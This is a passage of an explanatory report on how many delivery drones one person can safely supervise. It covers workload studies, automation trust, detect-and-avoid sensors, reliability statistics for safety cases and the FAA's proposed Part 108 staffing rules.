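Most of the errors came from supervisors who missed the weather update. In the first session, the update was a line of aviation code showing that the wind had risen from 12 knots to 22. More than two minutes later, four of the six supervisors had not paused launches, and three still had not after nearly six minutes. The researchers had told most of the supervisors roughly when to expect an update. In the second session, when the problem was low cloud, one supervisor had still not acted by the last question.

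If flights last ten minutes, a fleet with 30 drones in the air launches about three a minute, and a fleet with 76 launches nearly eight. A supervisor who stops launches six minutes late therefore sends about 18 drones into bad weather in the smaller fleet and 46 in the larger one. Even if supervisors are equally likely to miss a warning at either ratio, each miss puts more drones at risk at the higher one, and the workload scores do not measure that difference.

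Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. Every supervisor had the larger fleet in the second session, after an hour of practice with the same sequence of events. They rated their own workload at 21 to 24 out of 100 in the first session and 18 in the second, which suggests that practice made the job easier and could have hidden an increase caused by the extra drones. Half the supervisors should have had the larger fleet first, so that practice did not always favor it.

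The experiment also compared only large numbers of drones, with no session of one or five, so it cannot show whether performance had already suffered by the time a supervisor had 27. It left out the "land now" command, the one most likely to require a judgement about a particular drone. Six people are too few to estimate how often rare mistakes happen. When two crewed aircraft appeared, workload did rise slightly with the number of drones towards the end of the block, although it stayed far below overload.

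Wing's involvement is another reason for caution. An outside research grant supported the work, but Wing supplied the supervisors, the simulator and the staff who triggered the aircraft encounters, and it has a commercial interest in high ratios of drones to supervisors. But outsiders could not have tested working supervisors on the software they normally use without Wing's help, and the researchers did report the missed weather updates.

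The study shows that a person whose job is to watch the airspace and pause launches is not obviously busier with 76 drones than with 30, although the theory based on ground robots predicted otherwise. But in the one test that required them to act, the supervisors did badly with the smaller fleet, which suggests that the number of drones was not their main problem.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

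Before the Wing study, Adams had worked on a military project with more vehicles per supervisor and a harder task. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In November 2021 the team tested small drones and wheeled robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in the last field trial of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset directed the search of the town. On most days the team had between 80 and 140 real vehicles ready, and it sometimes added simulated ones.

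The commander rarely dealt with vehicles one by one, and much of the time one decision covered many of them. A typical order was to survey a particular building. Software then chose which drones to send, planned their routes and replaced those with low batteries.

The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, using a method similar to the one they later used at Wing. The average was about 47, compared with 29 at Wing. Of the 12,181 estimates, 377, or about 3%, were in overload. These occurred in eight of the 12 shifts the researchers recorded, so the commanders crossed the threshold repeatedly, usually for a short time.

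Much of the 3% of the time that the commander was overloaded came when things were going wrong. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, during a long series of radio network failures, while the commander was building orders by hand and trying to get the system to accept them. On another day, the team launched as many vehicles as possible in front of visiting officials, and many got in each other's way. The commander was overloaded for 16% of the first 35 minutes and 5% of the rest of that shift.

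The day of the network failures was also the windiest, with gusts of 28 miles an hour. Soon after a mass launch, drones of one older model began to fall out of the sky. The commander's display was not receiving the vehicles' positions. About six minutes passed between the launch and the first attempts to order the remaining drones of that model home, while colleagues urged the commander to bring them back. With a smaller fleet, the display would still have failed, but fewer drones would have been in the air.

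One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles because it was mixing real drones with simulated ones. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the crew near the launch area. The commander had been able to manage a hundred robots by treating them as a few groups, but now had to make a separate decision about each vehicle, as in the example of the 50 drones.

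The trial probably overstates how many robots one person can supervise. Its only two commanders had helped to develop the system and had years of practice with it. Other people changed batteries, watched for hazards in the field and ran the software that passed on the orders, so "one person" refers only to whoever gave the commands. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so they estimated visual workload using an average from a model, although they expected vision to be one of the main demands of the job. Adams said in a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* that the work was not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

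### When each drone needs help

Some recent research has tried to raise the limit with better displays. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset display that shows the drones flying over a miniature three-dimensional city. The user can follow the whole fleet, redraw one drone's route, or take over and fly it by hand. Six experienced drone pilots used it to supervise simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in an order that varied between pilots. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display, and asked the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

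| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, rated by the pilot (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

In the study by Xu and colleagues, pilots were clearly less aware of the situation when they supervised more drones, and most of the loss came between five drones and ten. That drop would fit the usual limit on how many separate things a person can take in at once, which *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) gives as seven, plus or minus two. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while remaining aware of the situation, but ten seems generous, since the pilots' awareness score had fallen by about a quarter at that point.

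The larger fleets still got more done. Multiplying the last row by the number of drones gives about 198 inspection points with five drones, 382 with ten and 482 with 15. Going from ten drones to 15 added less than going from five to ten, but that may be because the site had only 532 points to inspect. A company that looked only at output would choose 15 drones, but one of the pilots said of the larger fleets, "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator."

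With five drones, the pilots adjusted routes to finish buildings sooner, but with 15, some stopped trying to improve the plan and responded only to warnings. One described repeatedly running through a mental checklist of the drones' spacing, the buildings' progress, the audio alarms and the batteries. Wing's supervisors already work in roughly this way, except that a drone in Xu and colleagues' simulator could lose its satellite position and need someone to fly it to open space. Each extra drone added work because it meant more of these failures.

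That difference probably explains most of the gap between the two experiments' results. A police pilot with four drones may have to take over any of them and also watch the video, so the job is much closer to the one in the Singapore simulation than to the one in Wing's experiment. Wing's result with 76 drones is therefore weak evidence about whether a police pilot can handle more than four.

Other experiments have found that the number of robots affects people who work with them directly. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder when more robots in a swarm were active, particularly in longer sessions, and their emotional arousal also rose.

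Software can already coordinate more aircraft than any of these people supervised. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft and lets a person override it. The override is useful only if that person knows when to use it.

### Hours with nothing to do

The Wing study was designed to look for overload, but its supervisors were closer to having too little to do. Their own workload ratings in the second session averaged 18, which is in the underload range. The sensor-based estimate was a little higher, at 29. In the DARPA trial, where the researchers had set the underload threshold at 25 instead of 20, supervisors with 24 nests and about 30 drones averaged 24.5 during their last quiet block, which counts as underload. Adams, Hamell and Walker note that people tend to perform worse when their workload is too low or too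 high.

One reason is that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Laboratory studies since the 1940s have often found it within the first half hour. Conscientious people are affected too, because sustained watching is tiring even when nothing happens.

The missed weather updates may be an example. In the first session, the supervisors' workload fell from one quiet block to the next, and the bad weather came after 52 minutes. But in the second session, five of the six had paused launches by the last question, which also came at the end of an hour. By then they knew the weather might change and what to do about it. A few digits in a line of code are also easy to miss at any time. Unfamiliarity and a poor display may therefore explain the misses better than fatigue. Fatigue could have a greater effect in a real shift, which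 lasts much longer than an hour.

Supervisors can also come to trust automation more than they should. If the software deals correctly with 99 hazards out of 100, a supervisor who double-checks every one will reasonably start to think that checking is a waste of effort. When the software misses the hundredth, the supervisor may take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. As the software improves, people learn from experience to rely on it more, and they are less prepared when it fails.

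Trusting the software too little is also a problem. Olsen and Wood's users kept interrupting robots that were doing fine, and a supervisor who did the same with 50 drones would have no time left for the one with a real problem. Ideally, supervisors would trust the software in the conditions it handles well and check it in the others, but a person who almost never sees it fail has little chance to learn when to check it.

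Xu and colleagues describe two further difficulties when a supervisor steps in. People who have not been engaged in a task are slower to intervene, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. They may also make a mode error, such as assuming that a drone is flying itself when it is waiting for manual control. Fleet-wide commands reduce the risk of mode errors because the supervisor never takes over an individual drone, but they still have to notice that something is wrong.

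Giving each supervisor more drones has a small safety benefit, because the supervisor sees failures more often and so gets more regular practice. In the earlier example, the automation mishandles ten hazards in every million flights. A supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year with one drone in the air, making six flights an hour, would see such a failure about once in eight years. With 20 drones, this rises to about once in five months, and with 50, once in two months. Even two months is a long gap between the failures the supervisor is there to handle, and no experiment has come close to reproducing it. The Wing simulation fitted three kinds of event into an hour, and Xu and colleagues fitted several failures into seven minutes.

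Giving supervisors more to do can relieve underload, but the extra work can interfere with their response when something goes wrong. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in computer simulations that people supervising robots may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. A supervisor with 50 drones who is busy 8% of the time has plenty of capacity to handle a sudden storm, but is likely to be bored beforehand. Shorter watches would reduce the boredom, but would require more staff or more time on other duties.

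A company could also test how alert its supervisors are, as airport security systems do by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners watch. Once a shift, the company could put a simulated helicopter or a sudden change in the wind on a supervisor's screen and time the response. Twenty supervisors each working 225 shifts a year would provide 4,500 measurements, during real work and at every hour of the shift. The company could then compare how often supervisors miss these tests with 20 drones and with 50, which would take far less time than waiting for enough crashes to compare.

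## What has to replace the supervisor, and can it be shown to be safe?

A company that removes the supervisor still has to keep its drones away from helicopters and from each other, stop launches in bad weather, and bring a faulty drone down without hurting anyone. Equipment exists for each of these jobs, and many drones already rely on it for most of the work. The FAA's proposed rule, Part 108, would increase that reliance. According to the agency's *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025), the rule would move some responsibility for safety "from humans to systems and from individuals to organizations".

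The company also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the operation is safe enough to be allowed. The evidence may be harder to get than the equipment, because the worst accidents are rare.

### Finding other aircraft

Aircraft are easiest to find when they broadcast their position by ADS-B. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that aircraft send this signal at least once a second, while radar sweeps every 5 to 12 seconds. One company told GAO that its drones pick up the signal from a few miles away.

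The drone then has to get out of the way. With many of today's tools, a person has to watch for the other aircraft on a screen and move the drone. A company can't remove that person until software also chooses and flies the manoeuvre, as it already does on some drones. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes how the ACAS family of collision-avoidance systems chooses a manoeuvre. Engineers simulate many combinations of position and speed in advance and build a table that scores each possible response to them. In flight, the software looks up the response with the best score. FAA officials told GAO that work on adapting ACAS to drones is at an early stage.

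An ADS-B receiver can't detect aircraft that don't broadcast. US rules require ADS-B mainly near busy airports and at higher altitudes, so gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters can fly low without it. The FAA also lets some police and military aircraft switch it off. A drone needs another kind of sensor to detect these aircraft.

| Equipment | How it finds an aircraft | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
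| ADS-B receiver | Picks up the aircraft's own broadcast | Silent aircraft, hills in the way, jammed or faked GPS |
| Camera | Looks for the aircraft's shape | Cloud, darkness, birds |
| Microphone | Matches engine and propeller noise to known sounds | Wind and road traffic |
| Ground radar | Bounces a radio signal off the aircraft | Short range, hard to move |

A camera can confuse a distant helicopter with a nearby bird, because a helicopter ten feet wide, seen head-on from a mile away, looks as big as a bird with a two-foot wingspan a fifth of a mile away. A drone that dodged everything that might be a helicopter would spend much of its time avoiding birds, so its software has to tell them apart. If the helicopter is a mile away and the two aircraft are closing at 200 miles an hour, the software has 18 seconds to do this and move the drone out of the way.

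A second sensor could still make a large difference. Suppose 90% of low-flying aircraft broadcast, a receiver detects 99% of those, and a camera detects 80% of all aircraft. The receiver alone misses 10.9% of aircraft, and even a perfect receiver would miss the 10% that don't broadcast. If their failures are independent, the receiver and camera together miss about 2.2%. GAO's account of the real sensors comes from interviews with 25 organisations, including Wing and Zipline, so it doesn't provide measured rates to replace these assumed ones.

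Extra sensors also add weight, which makes a drone more dangerous if it hits something. The FAA proposed requiring drones to detect silent aircraft only in the airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) reports that some commenters still objected that the technology was prohibitively expensive and that nobody had adequately proved its value. CSIS wants the requirement wherever drones are likely to meet silent aircraft, because population density is a poor predictor of how many aircraft are overhead.

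Removing a remote supervisor probably makes little difference to this problem. The supervisor's map shows only the aircraft that the equipment has already found, so spotting a helicopter that wasn't broadcasting its position depended on the visual observer outdoors.

### The missing plan

The FAA's long-term plan is for every aircraft to share its position electronically, with the first capabilities working by about 2035. ADS-B can't provide this because the FAA generally forbids small drones to transmit it. So many extra signals could swamp the frequency and endanger crewed aircraft. Small drones can still receive other aircraft's positions, but officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid aircraft.

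GAO found that the FAA had no specific plan for developing a two-way replacement. The agency's roadmap schedules detect-and-avoid work for drones from 2024 to 2030, but its milestones stop in 2026. FAA officials said they had limited resources and had put them into Part 108 and waivers. GAO recommended that the FAA specify responsibilities, costs and technical milestones.

The Department of Transportation agreed with the recommendation. NASA suggested that the FAA also consult other federal agencies about their drone needs, which GAO called useful but beyond the scope of its review. The FAA replied that "efforts are underway", according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace. GAO lists the recommendation as open on its web page about the review. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) includes a shift to "electronic situational awareness" among its goals for 2026 to 2030,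 but it gives no costs and doesn't divide the work between government and industry.

A cheap portable beacon for crewed aircraft could help sooner. The FAA and manufacturers tested prototypes in 2024 and found that the signal weakened depending on where the pilot mounted the beacon, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and that these losses could multiply when combined. The FAA already has a standard for a simpler beacon, but GAO reports that no manufacturer has made one, partly because of the cost. Some pilots also don't want to be tracked. Drone companies should therefore expect to spend years sharing low airspace with aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

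### Keeping drones away from each other

If Wing had 330 drones in the air over Houston, as its plans would allow, there would be 54,285 pairs of drones that could collide. No supervisor could check them all, so software has to do the checking however many people a company employs.

In "strategic deconfliction", as DroneLife describes it, a data service checks each planned flight against other companies' plans before take-off. If two drones would be in the same place at the same time, one takes another route or waits. In flight, "conformance monitoring" checks that each drone is keeping to its plan, and if one strays, the service can warn everyone else nearby. Companies already share plans this way around Dallas, and the FAA concluded from their experience that industry can run much of the system itself.

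The plans cover only drones. The EAA, an association of light-aircraft owners, calls the service "strictly a drone-to-drone service" that doesn't work with air traffic control's technology (General Aviation News, 2025). A plan also stops being useful when a drone can't follow it. A drone with a faulty GPS receiver may report that it is on course when it isn't, and a sudden storm can force dozens of drones to abandon their plans within a minute.

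The drones then need some way to detect each other, and the technology for this is weak. They can't transmit ADS-B. Most have to broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal meant for identifying drones, but researchers told GAO that its range varies greatly even among beacons that meet the FAA's standard. In 2023 the FAA was still asking the industry which kind of drone-to-drone link to use.

### Weather, lost links and falling drones

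Pausing launches in bad weather may be the easiest task to automate. A program compares the wind speed with a limit and holds every drone on the ground while the wind is above it. With the larger fleet in the Wing experiment, a supervisor who was six minutes late sent 46 drones into bad weather, while a program that reacted within ten seconds would send one or two.

But the program needs to know the wind where the drones fly, which can be much stronger than at the launch site. Drones already in the air can help measure it, because a drone that uses more power than planned is probably flying against the wind. If several drones do so at once, the program could stop launches before any forecast changes. Ice and low cloud are harder to detect. A cautious limit also cancels flights that would have been safe.

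A drone needs onboard instructions for what to do if it loses its radio link. It might wait 20 seconds for the link to return, then fly home or land at a site chosen before the flight. Part 108 would require companies to have procedures for this, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. A crane that went up that morning can block a fixed route home, and a car park chosen as a landing site because it was empty on Sunday may be full on Monday. If a mobile network fails, many drones may return at once. If 20 arrive at a base that can land one every 30 seconds, the last would need enough battery to wait nearly ten minutes.

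A drone that can always finish a flight safely after losing its link can already do most of what flying without a supervisor requires. It still lacks the outside information that a supervisor would receive, such as a fire chief's phone call about a helicopter.

A parachute can slow the fall of a drone that can no longer fly. Slowing it from 80 miles an hour to 16 cuts the energy of the impact to one twenty-fifth. But in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, a drone descending from 200 feet at 16 miles an hour would drift about 250 feet, perhaps onto a road. Parachutes also need height to open. A Wing drone that lost power while lowering a package from 23 feet would reach the ground in 1.2 seconds, so a parachute is least useful during delivery, when the drone is closest to the customer.

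Whether a parachute helps also depends on what triggers it. False altitude readings caused two crashes at Amazon's test range, and a parachute that relied on the same readings would not have opened.

### One program, one mistake

Ten supervisors make different mistakes at different times. One may misread a weather report while the other nine read it correctly. If one program replaces all ten, those scattered errors disappear, but every drone now has the same faults.

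Suppose a company keeps 300 drones in the air, and human errors bring down one a month. It switches to software that never makes those errors but has a hidden fault that brings down all 300 at once every 25 years on average. The average is still 12 crashes a year, but the company can no longer learn from a crash each month, and the software's record may look perfect for decades before drones fall all over a city within a minute. A bad update, a wrong map, jammed GPS or the failure of a data service that every drone uses could cause such a common-cause event.

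A second copy of the program wouldn't help as a backup, because both copies would fail together. The backup has to work differently, even though building two different systems costs more than building one. It could be a parachute with its own motion sensor, or a camera that doesn't depend on GPS. CSIS makes a similar case for independent detect-and-avoid equipment that still works when shared plans and broadcasts fail.

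When all drones run the same software, engineers who find a fault can fix it on all of them overnight, whereas each new supervisor has to learn to avoid the same mistake.

Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few drones first. If the update has a fault that occurs once in 50 flight hours on average, three drones flying 15 hours a day for a week would have a 99.8% chance of revealing it. They would probably miss a fault that appears only in freezing rain, or only when 300 drones contact the same server. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach for self-driving cars, "confidence bootstrapping", which limits the risk early on while evidence from safe operation accumulates.

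### Three million hours without a failure

How long does a company have to fly before it can say that failures are rare? If failures happen independently at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n hours with no failures:

95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n per hour, a company would have less than a 5% chance of getting through n hours without a failure. To show that failures happen less than once in a million hours, it therefore needs about three million failure-free hours. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

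With ten-minute flights, the time this takes depends heavily on the size of the service.

| Service | Flights a day | Time to fly three million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Manna's Blanchardstown site, average over 18 months | 82 | 600 years |
| Amazon, at its stated 2026 rate | 6,000 | 8 years |
| Wing's Houston plan, at its maximum | 30,000 | 20 months |
| Uber's goal for 2029 | 1,000,000 | 18 days |

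Large fleets gather evidence faster, but they also need a lower failure rate per hour. At one failure per million hours, Amazon's service would have a failure about every three years, while a service making a million flights a day would have about 61 a year. If the public will accept one serious accident a year from the whole fleet, showing that the rate is below this takes three accident-free years, however many drones the company flies.

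Common-cause events weaken the evidence further. If 300 drones running the same software fly on the same calm afternoon, they test it in only one afternoon's weather. If Wing had no fleet-wide failure during its 20 months in Houston, or about 600 days, the 3/n rule would show only that such failures happen less than once in 200 days. Adding drones doesn't improve that figure. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) address a related problem by treating the chance of a failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown.

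The hours must also resemble the flights that the company wants permission for. If supervisors were on duty, the company has to count every intervention that a drone needed as a failure, because counting only crashes would show how safe the drones are with supervisors.

### Evidence from simulations and tests

Simulation can produce rare situations far more often than real flights do. Suppose a drone has one potential collision every 10,000 flight hours, and its software fails to avoid one in 10,000 of these encounters. Real flights would produce one failure every 100 million hours on average. A simulation of a million such encounters would produce about 100.

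For decades, aviation engineers have tested avoidance systems by drawing random encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft fly and counting how often the system fails. The model has to match the airspace where the drone will fly. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) notes that the standard US models were not good enough for small drones below 500 feet, where nearly all delivery drones fly. Newer models treat helicopters separately from aeroplanes.

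Engineers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to appear at random. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to a collision-avoidance system for airliners. The program looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't show how often they will occur, and it can't find failures caused by hazards that the simulation's designers didn't think to include, such as a crane.

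Testing components separately can greatly reduce the flying needed to show that a drone is safe. Suppose a company flies 300,000 hours without a drone losing control, and drops a parachute 300 times without a failure. By the 3/n rule, drones lose control less than once in 100,000 hours and the parachute fails less than 1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives less than one uncontrolled fall in ten million hours. Showing that by flying alone would take 30 million hours. Confidence in the combined figure is somewhat lower than in each separate figure, but at least 90%. The multiplication is valid only if whatever makes the drone lose control doesn't also disable the parachute.

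Near misses also provide evidence about safety. Part 108 would require companies to report events such as precautionary landings, lost links and data service failures. Drones can record every aircraft they avoid, which gives a more complete record than relying on people to report close calls. But encounters that neither the drone nor the other aircraft's pilot detects go unrecorded, and these may be the most dangerous.

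Conservative Bayesian inference combines flight hours with evidence from design reviews, simulations and component tests. Assessors state how confident that evidence makes them in the system, then make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement. For example, they might start out 90% confident that failures happen less than once in ten million hours. They would then need about 830,000 failure-free hours, instead of three million, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million hours. If they start out only 50% confident, they need about 3.3 million hours, so the earlier evidence doesn't reduce the flying required.

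*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that this could reduce testing to a feasible amount for a system that assessors already trust. The weak point is that the 90% figure is a judgement, and a company under pressure to cut staff has a motive to be generous.

### What an update does to the record

On a strict view, every software update resets the count of test hours to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software. If Wing flew 5,000 hours a day in Houston and updated its software every month, it would collect about 150,000 hours on each version. Even a month without a failure would show only that failures happen less than once in 50,000 hours. To show that they happen less than once in a million hours, Wing would have to fly for 20 months without changing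 the software, even to fix faults it discovered.

Few companies would do that, and it might make the drones less safe. The FAA says a manufacturer might build a drone model for only a few months before redesigning it. The agency wants to base approvals on industry-agreed standards, partly so companies can make safety improvements quickly.

An update can change how safely a drone flies. The NTSB blamed a recent update for the false altitude readings at Amazon's test range, so the hours flown before that update were poor evidence about the drones that crashed.

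Some researchers propose giving old evidence partial credit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to include what assessors know about how the failure rate after a change relates to the rate before it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does something similar for a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new environment, and criticises the usual practice of counting all of the old evidence or none. As a rough illustration, if a company needs three million hours of evidence and its two million old hours count at a quarter of their value, it needs 2.5 million new ones.

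How much weight to give evidence from earlier versions depends on what changed. New colours on the supervisor's screen shouldn't affect it. New landing software should invalidate most of the earlier evidence about landings. Somebody also has to know which version flew which hours. Part 108 would require manufacturers to document their drones' configurations, and data services to record their software revisions.

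### Who can afford the proof?

Wages rise with the number of flights, whereas software costs about as much to design, test and get approved for ten drones as for ten thousand. If replacing supervisors cost a company $20 million a year, including tests of each new version, that would be about $9 a flight at Amazon's 6,000 flights a day, $1.83 at 30,000 and five cents at a million. A supervisor with 20 busy drones costs 64 cents a delivery, so the software would be cheaper only above about 86,000 flights a day. Within a city, ground radar also costs the same whether ten drones use it or a thousand.

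This favours large companies, but small ones may be able to buy the technology instead of developing it. Part 108 would let a company hire an outside data service, and would make manufacturers responsible for testing their aircraft against the industry's standards. A hundred small firms that flew the same drone with the same software could also pool their records, and at 30,000 hours each they would reach three million. But they would also share every fault in that software, so one bad update could bring down drones at all hundred firms.

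## How do regulators set the number of people required?

In the United States, the basic rule for small commercial drones is still one drone per pilot, though the FAA has granted many exceptions. The agency now proposes to let each drone's manufacturer state how many drones one person can oversee, as part of a design that requires the FAA's acceptance.

### One drone per pilot, unless waived

Under Part 107, nobody may act as the pilot, pilot in command or visual observer for more than one drone at a time. A company can ask the FAA to waive this limit, but it needs a separate waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

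The FAA can't waive the line-of-sight clause for a company that carries other people's goods for pay, so delivery companies fly under Part 135, the rules for charter airlines. They get exemptions from provisions that assume a cockpit, such as the requirement to keep the aircraft's papers on board. The FAA sets the number of drones per pilot in each company's approval.

Case-by-case approval lets the FAA examine each company's drones, software and routes before agreeing to a number of people, but it is slow. Pilot Institute, a school for drone pilots, gives the example of a pipeline company that needs 20 separate BVLOS waivers to keep its inspections running. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, calls the system a "patchwork" that has kept companies from expanding.

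The FAA spent years looking for a general rule. The effort included two trial programmes, begun in 2017 and 2020, and an advisory committee that reported in March 2022, according to the American Gas Association (2025), whose members inspect pipelines. The committee included Amazon and Wing, and its 70 recommendations shaped the Part 108 proposal, according to CSIS.

### A manager and a coordinator

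Part 108 would divide the pilot's responsibilities between two people. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that an "operations supervisor" would be "directly responsible for and the final authority" over the safety of all the company's flights. This person would be a manager and wouldn't have to watch any drones. A "flight coordinator" would have what the FAA calls tactical oversight of the aircraft, which is roughly the job supervisors do at Wing and Manna today.

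Neither would need a pilot certificate or a medical examination. The company would have to make sure both were qualified, and the Transportation Security Administration would check their backgrounds. A coordinator would need five hours' experience with the model of drone being flown in the previous 12 months. Both could work at most 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' rest before each shift. These limits guard against exhaustion but don't address the loss of attention that can set in within half an hour of watching.

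The coordinator would also have less control over the drone than a Part 107 pilot has. The FAA wants "simplified user interaction", which rules out joysticks, throttles and other controls for flying by hand. The coordinator could use buttons or a touchscreen to change the drone's speed, altitude or heading, but the drone would have to keep itself stable in bad weather or after an equipment failure. This would suit Wing, whose supervisors already have no joystick, but not a company that expects its pilots to take over by hand when something goes wrong.

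Accounts of the proposal differ on whether every flight would need a coordinator. NAAA, which represents crop-dusting pilots, wrote in an early summary that each company must have both an operations supervisor and a coordinator. DroneXL reports that a coordinator is needed only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require one. DroneXL's reading is probably right, because it is more specific and NAAA said it was still "in the early stages of digesting" the proposal.

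If so, Part 108 would already allow flights that nobody watches, as long as a manufacturer designed a drone for them and the FAA accepted it. The company would still need an operations supervisor, but that person would not have to be awake during the flights.

### The number in the manual

For drones that do need a coordinator, the manufacturer would state the maximum number of drones per coordinator in the operating instructions, alongside the drone's other limits. According to Pilot Institute, a manufacturer seeking FAA approval for a design would propose a way of showing that the drone meets the agency's requirements. The FAA would review the proposal, and the manufacturer would then declare that the drone complies. The manufacturer would also have to test every drone it builds, collect flight data, and open its facilities and records to the FAA on request.

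The manufacturer knows best how often its drones need help and what the coordinator's screen shows. But Wing, Zipline and Amazon all design the drones they fly, so each would propose its own staffing limit. A manufacturer that sells to other companies has a sales incentive to propose a high limit, because a drone with a limit of 50 per person is easier to sell than one with a limit of 10.

A single number may also be wrong for some buyers. The same model of drone might inspect solar farms in a desert or fly between cranes in a city, where it probably needs more attention. The instructions could vary the limit with conditions, for example 1:20 in calm weather and 1:5 when gusts exceed 20 miles an hour. A company would then have to keep extra coordinators on call or land most of its drones when the wind rose.

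### A hundred drones on a permit

The FAA would also limit smaller companies' fleets. Part 108 offers a permit for simpler operations and a certificate for riskier ones. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), these would replace the current waivers and exemptions. The table lists the main permit limits, as Pilot Institute summarises them.

| Use | Most drones on a permit | Heaviest drone |
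|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb |
| Surveying, inspection and patrol | 25 | 110 lb |
| Civic work, such as disaster response | 25 | 110 lb |
| Farming | 10 | 1,320 lb |

A permit would last two years and cover one type of work. The civic permit is for companies with a government contract and isn't meant to replace the separate authorisations that public agencies use to fly their own drones.

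Permit holders generally couldn't fly within half a mile of a gathering of 100 people or more, which would exclude much of a city. To fly there, they would need a certificate. A certificate would usually remove the limit on fleet size, but the company would have to assess the risks to people on the ground and to its radio links, run a formal training programme, and have a safety management system. A safety management system is a standing process for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them, and checking whether those measures work.

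The largest delivery companies would need certificates. Wing has planned 75 nests of 24 drones each for Houston, and just five of them would exceed the delivery permit's limit of 100 drones. Amazon's MK30, at about 83 pounds, is too heavy for a delivery permit, but certificated delivery drones could weigh up to 110 pounds.

The fleet limits don't require any particular number of staff. If a drone's instructions allowed one coordinator per 100 drones, a permit holder could fly its whole fleet with one coordinator. The limits do restrict how many drones a single bad update or storm could bring down, which a staffing ratio can't do. A company with 1,000 drones and 50 coordinators has the same ratio as one with 20 drones and one coordinator, but it can lose 50 times as many drones at once.

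### Why the FAA would drop the pilot's licence

The FAA argues that Part 107 regulates the pilot because the pilot flies the drone. Pilots must pass a knowledge test, but the rule requires little of the drone's reliability. Under Part 108, software would do the flying, so the agency would regulate the drone's design and the company instead. DroneXL quotes the FAA as saying that the industry has "increasingly come to rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention".

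This is a good reason not to test coordinators on flying skills they won't use, but a weaker reason to think they need little training. A coordinator still has to understand weather, know when a helicopter is a threat, and decide whether a missing drone means the others should stop. The accidents described earlier suggest that a person on the ground can help most by making these judgements. Companies already rely on technology, but that doesn't show how much safety the remaining people add.

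US agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of "significant" rules, and the FAA (2025) classifies Part 108 as one. Wages that companies no longer pay count as a benefit, and extra deaths count as a cost. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. Dividing $13 million by the saving per delivery gives the minimum number of deliveries there must be for each extra death if a staff cut is to pass such a test. The savings used here come from McKinsey's cost estimate.

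| Change in drones per supervisor | Saving per delivery | Deliveries per extra death at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 | $12.18 | 1.1 million |
| From 20 to 50 | $0.38 | 34 million |
| From 50 to no supervisor | $0.26 | 50 million |

Moving from one drone per supervisor to 20 would be worthwhile on this measure unless it caused about one extra death per million deliveries, which would be a very high rate. The case for moving from 20 to 50 is much less clear-cut. At Amazon's rate of 6,000 flights a day, one extra death in 16 years would cancel the saving, and the company could not detect such a small change in its own records. A collision that killed five people in a helicopter would cancel the saving on 170 million deliveries.

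The calculation leaves out injuries, damage and the benefits of deliveries that would otherwise not happen. It also treats a dollar saved by a company as equal to a dollar's worth of risk to a stranger. People under the flight path might reasonably object to bearing the risk when most of the saving goes to the company.

### Who has to look out for whom?

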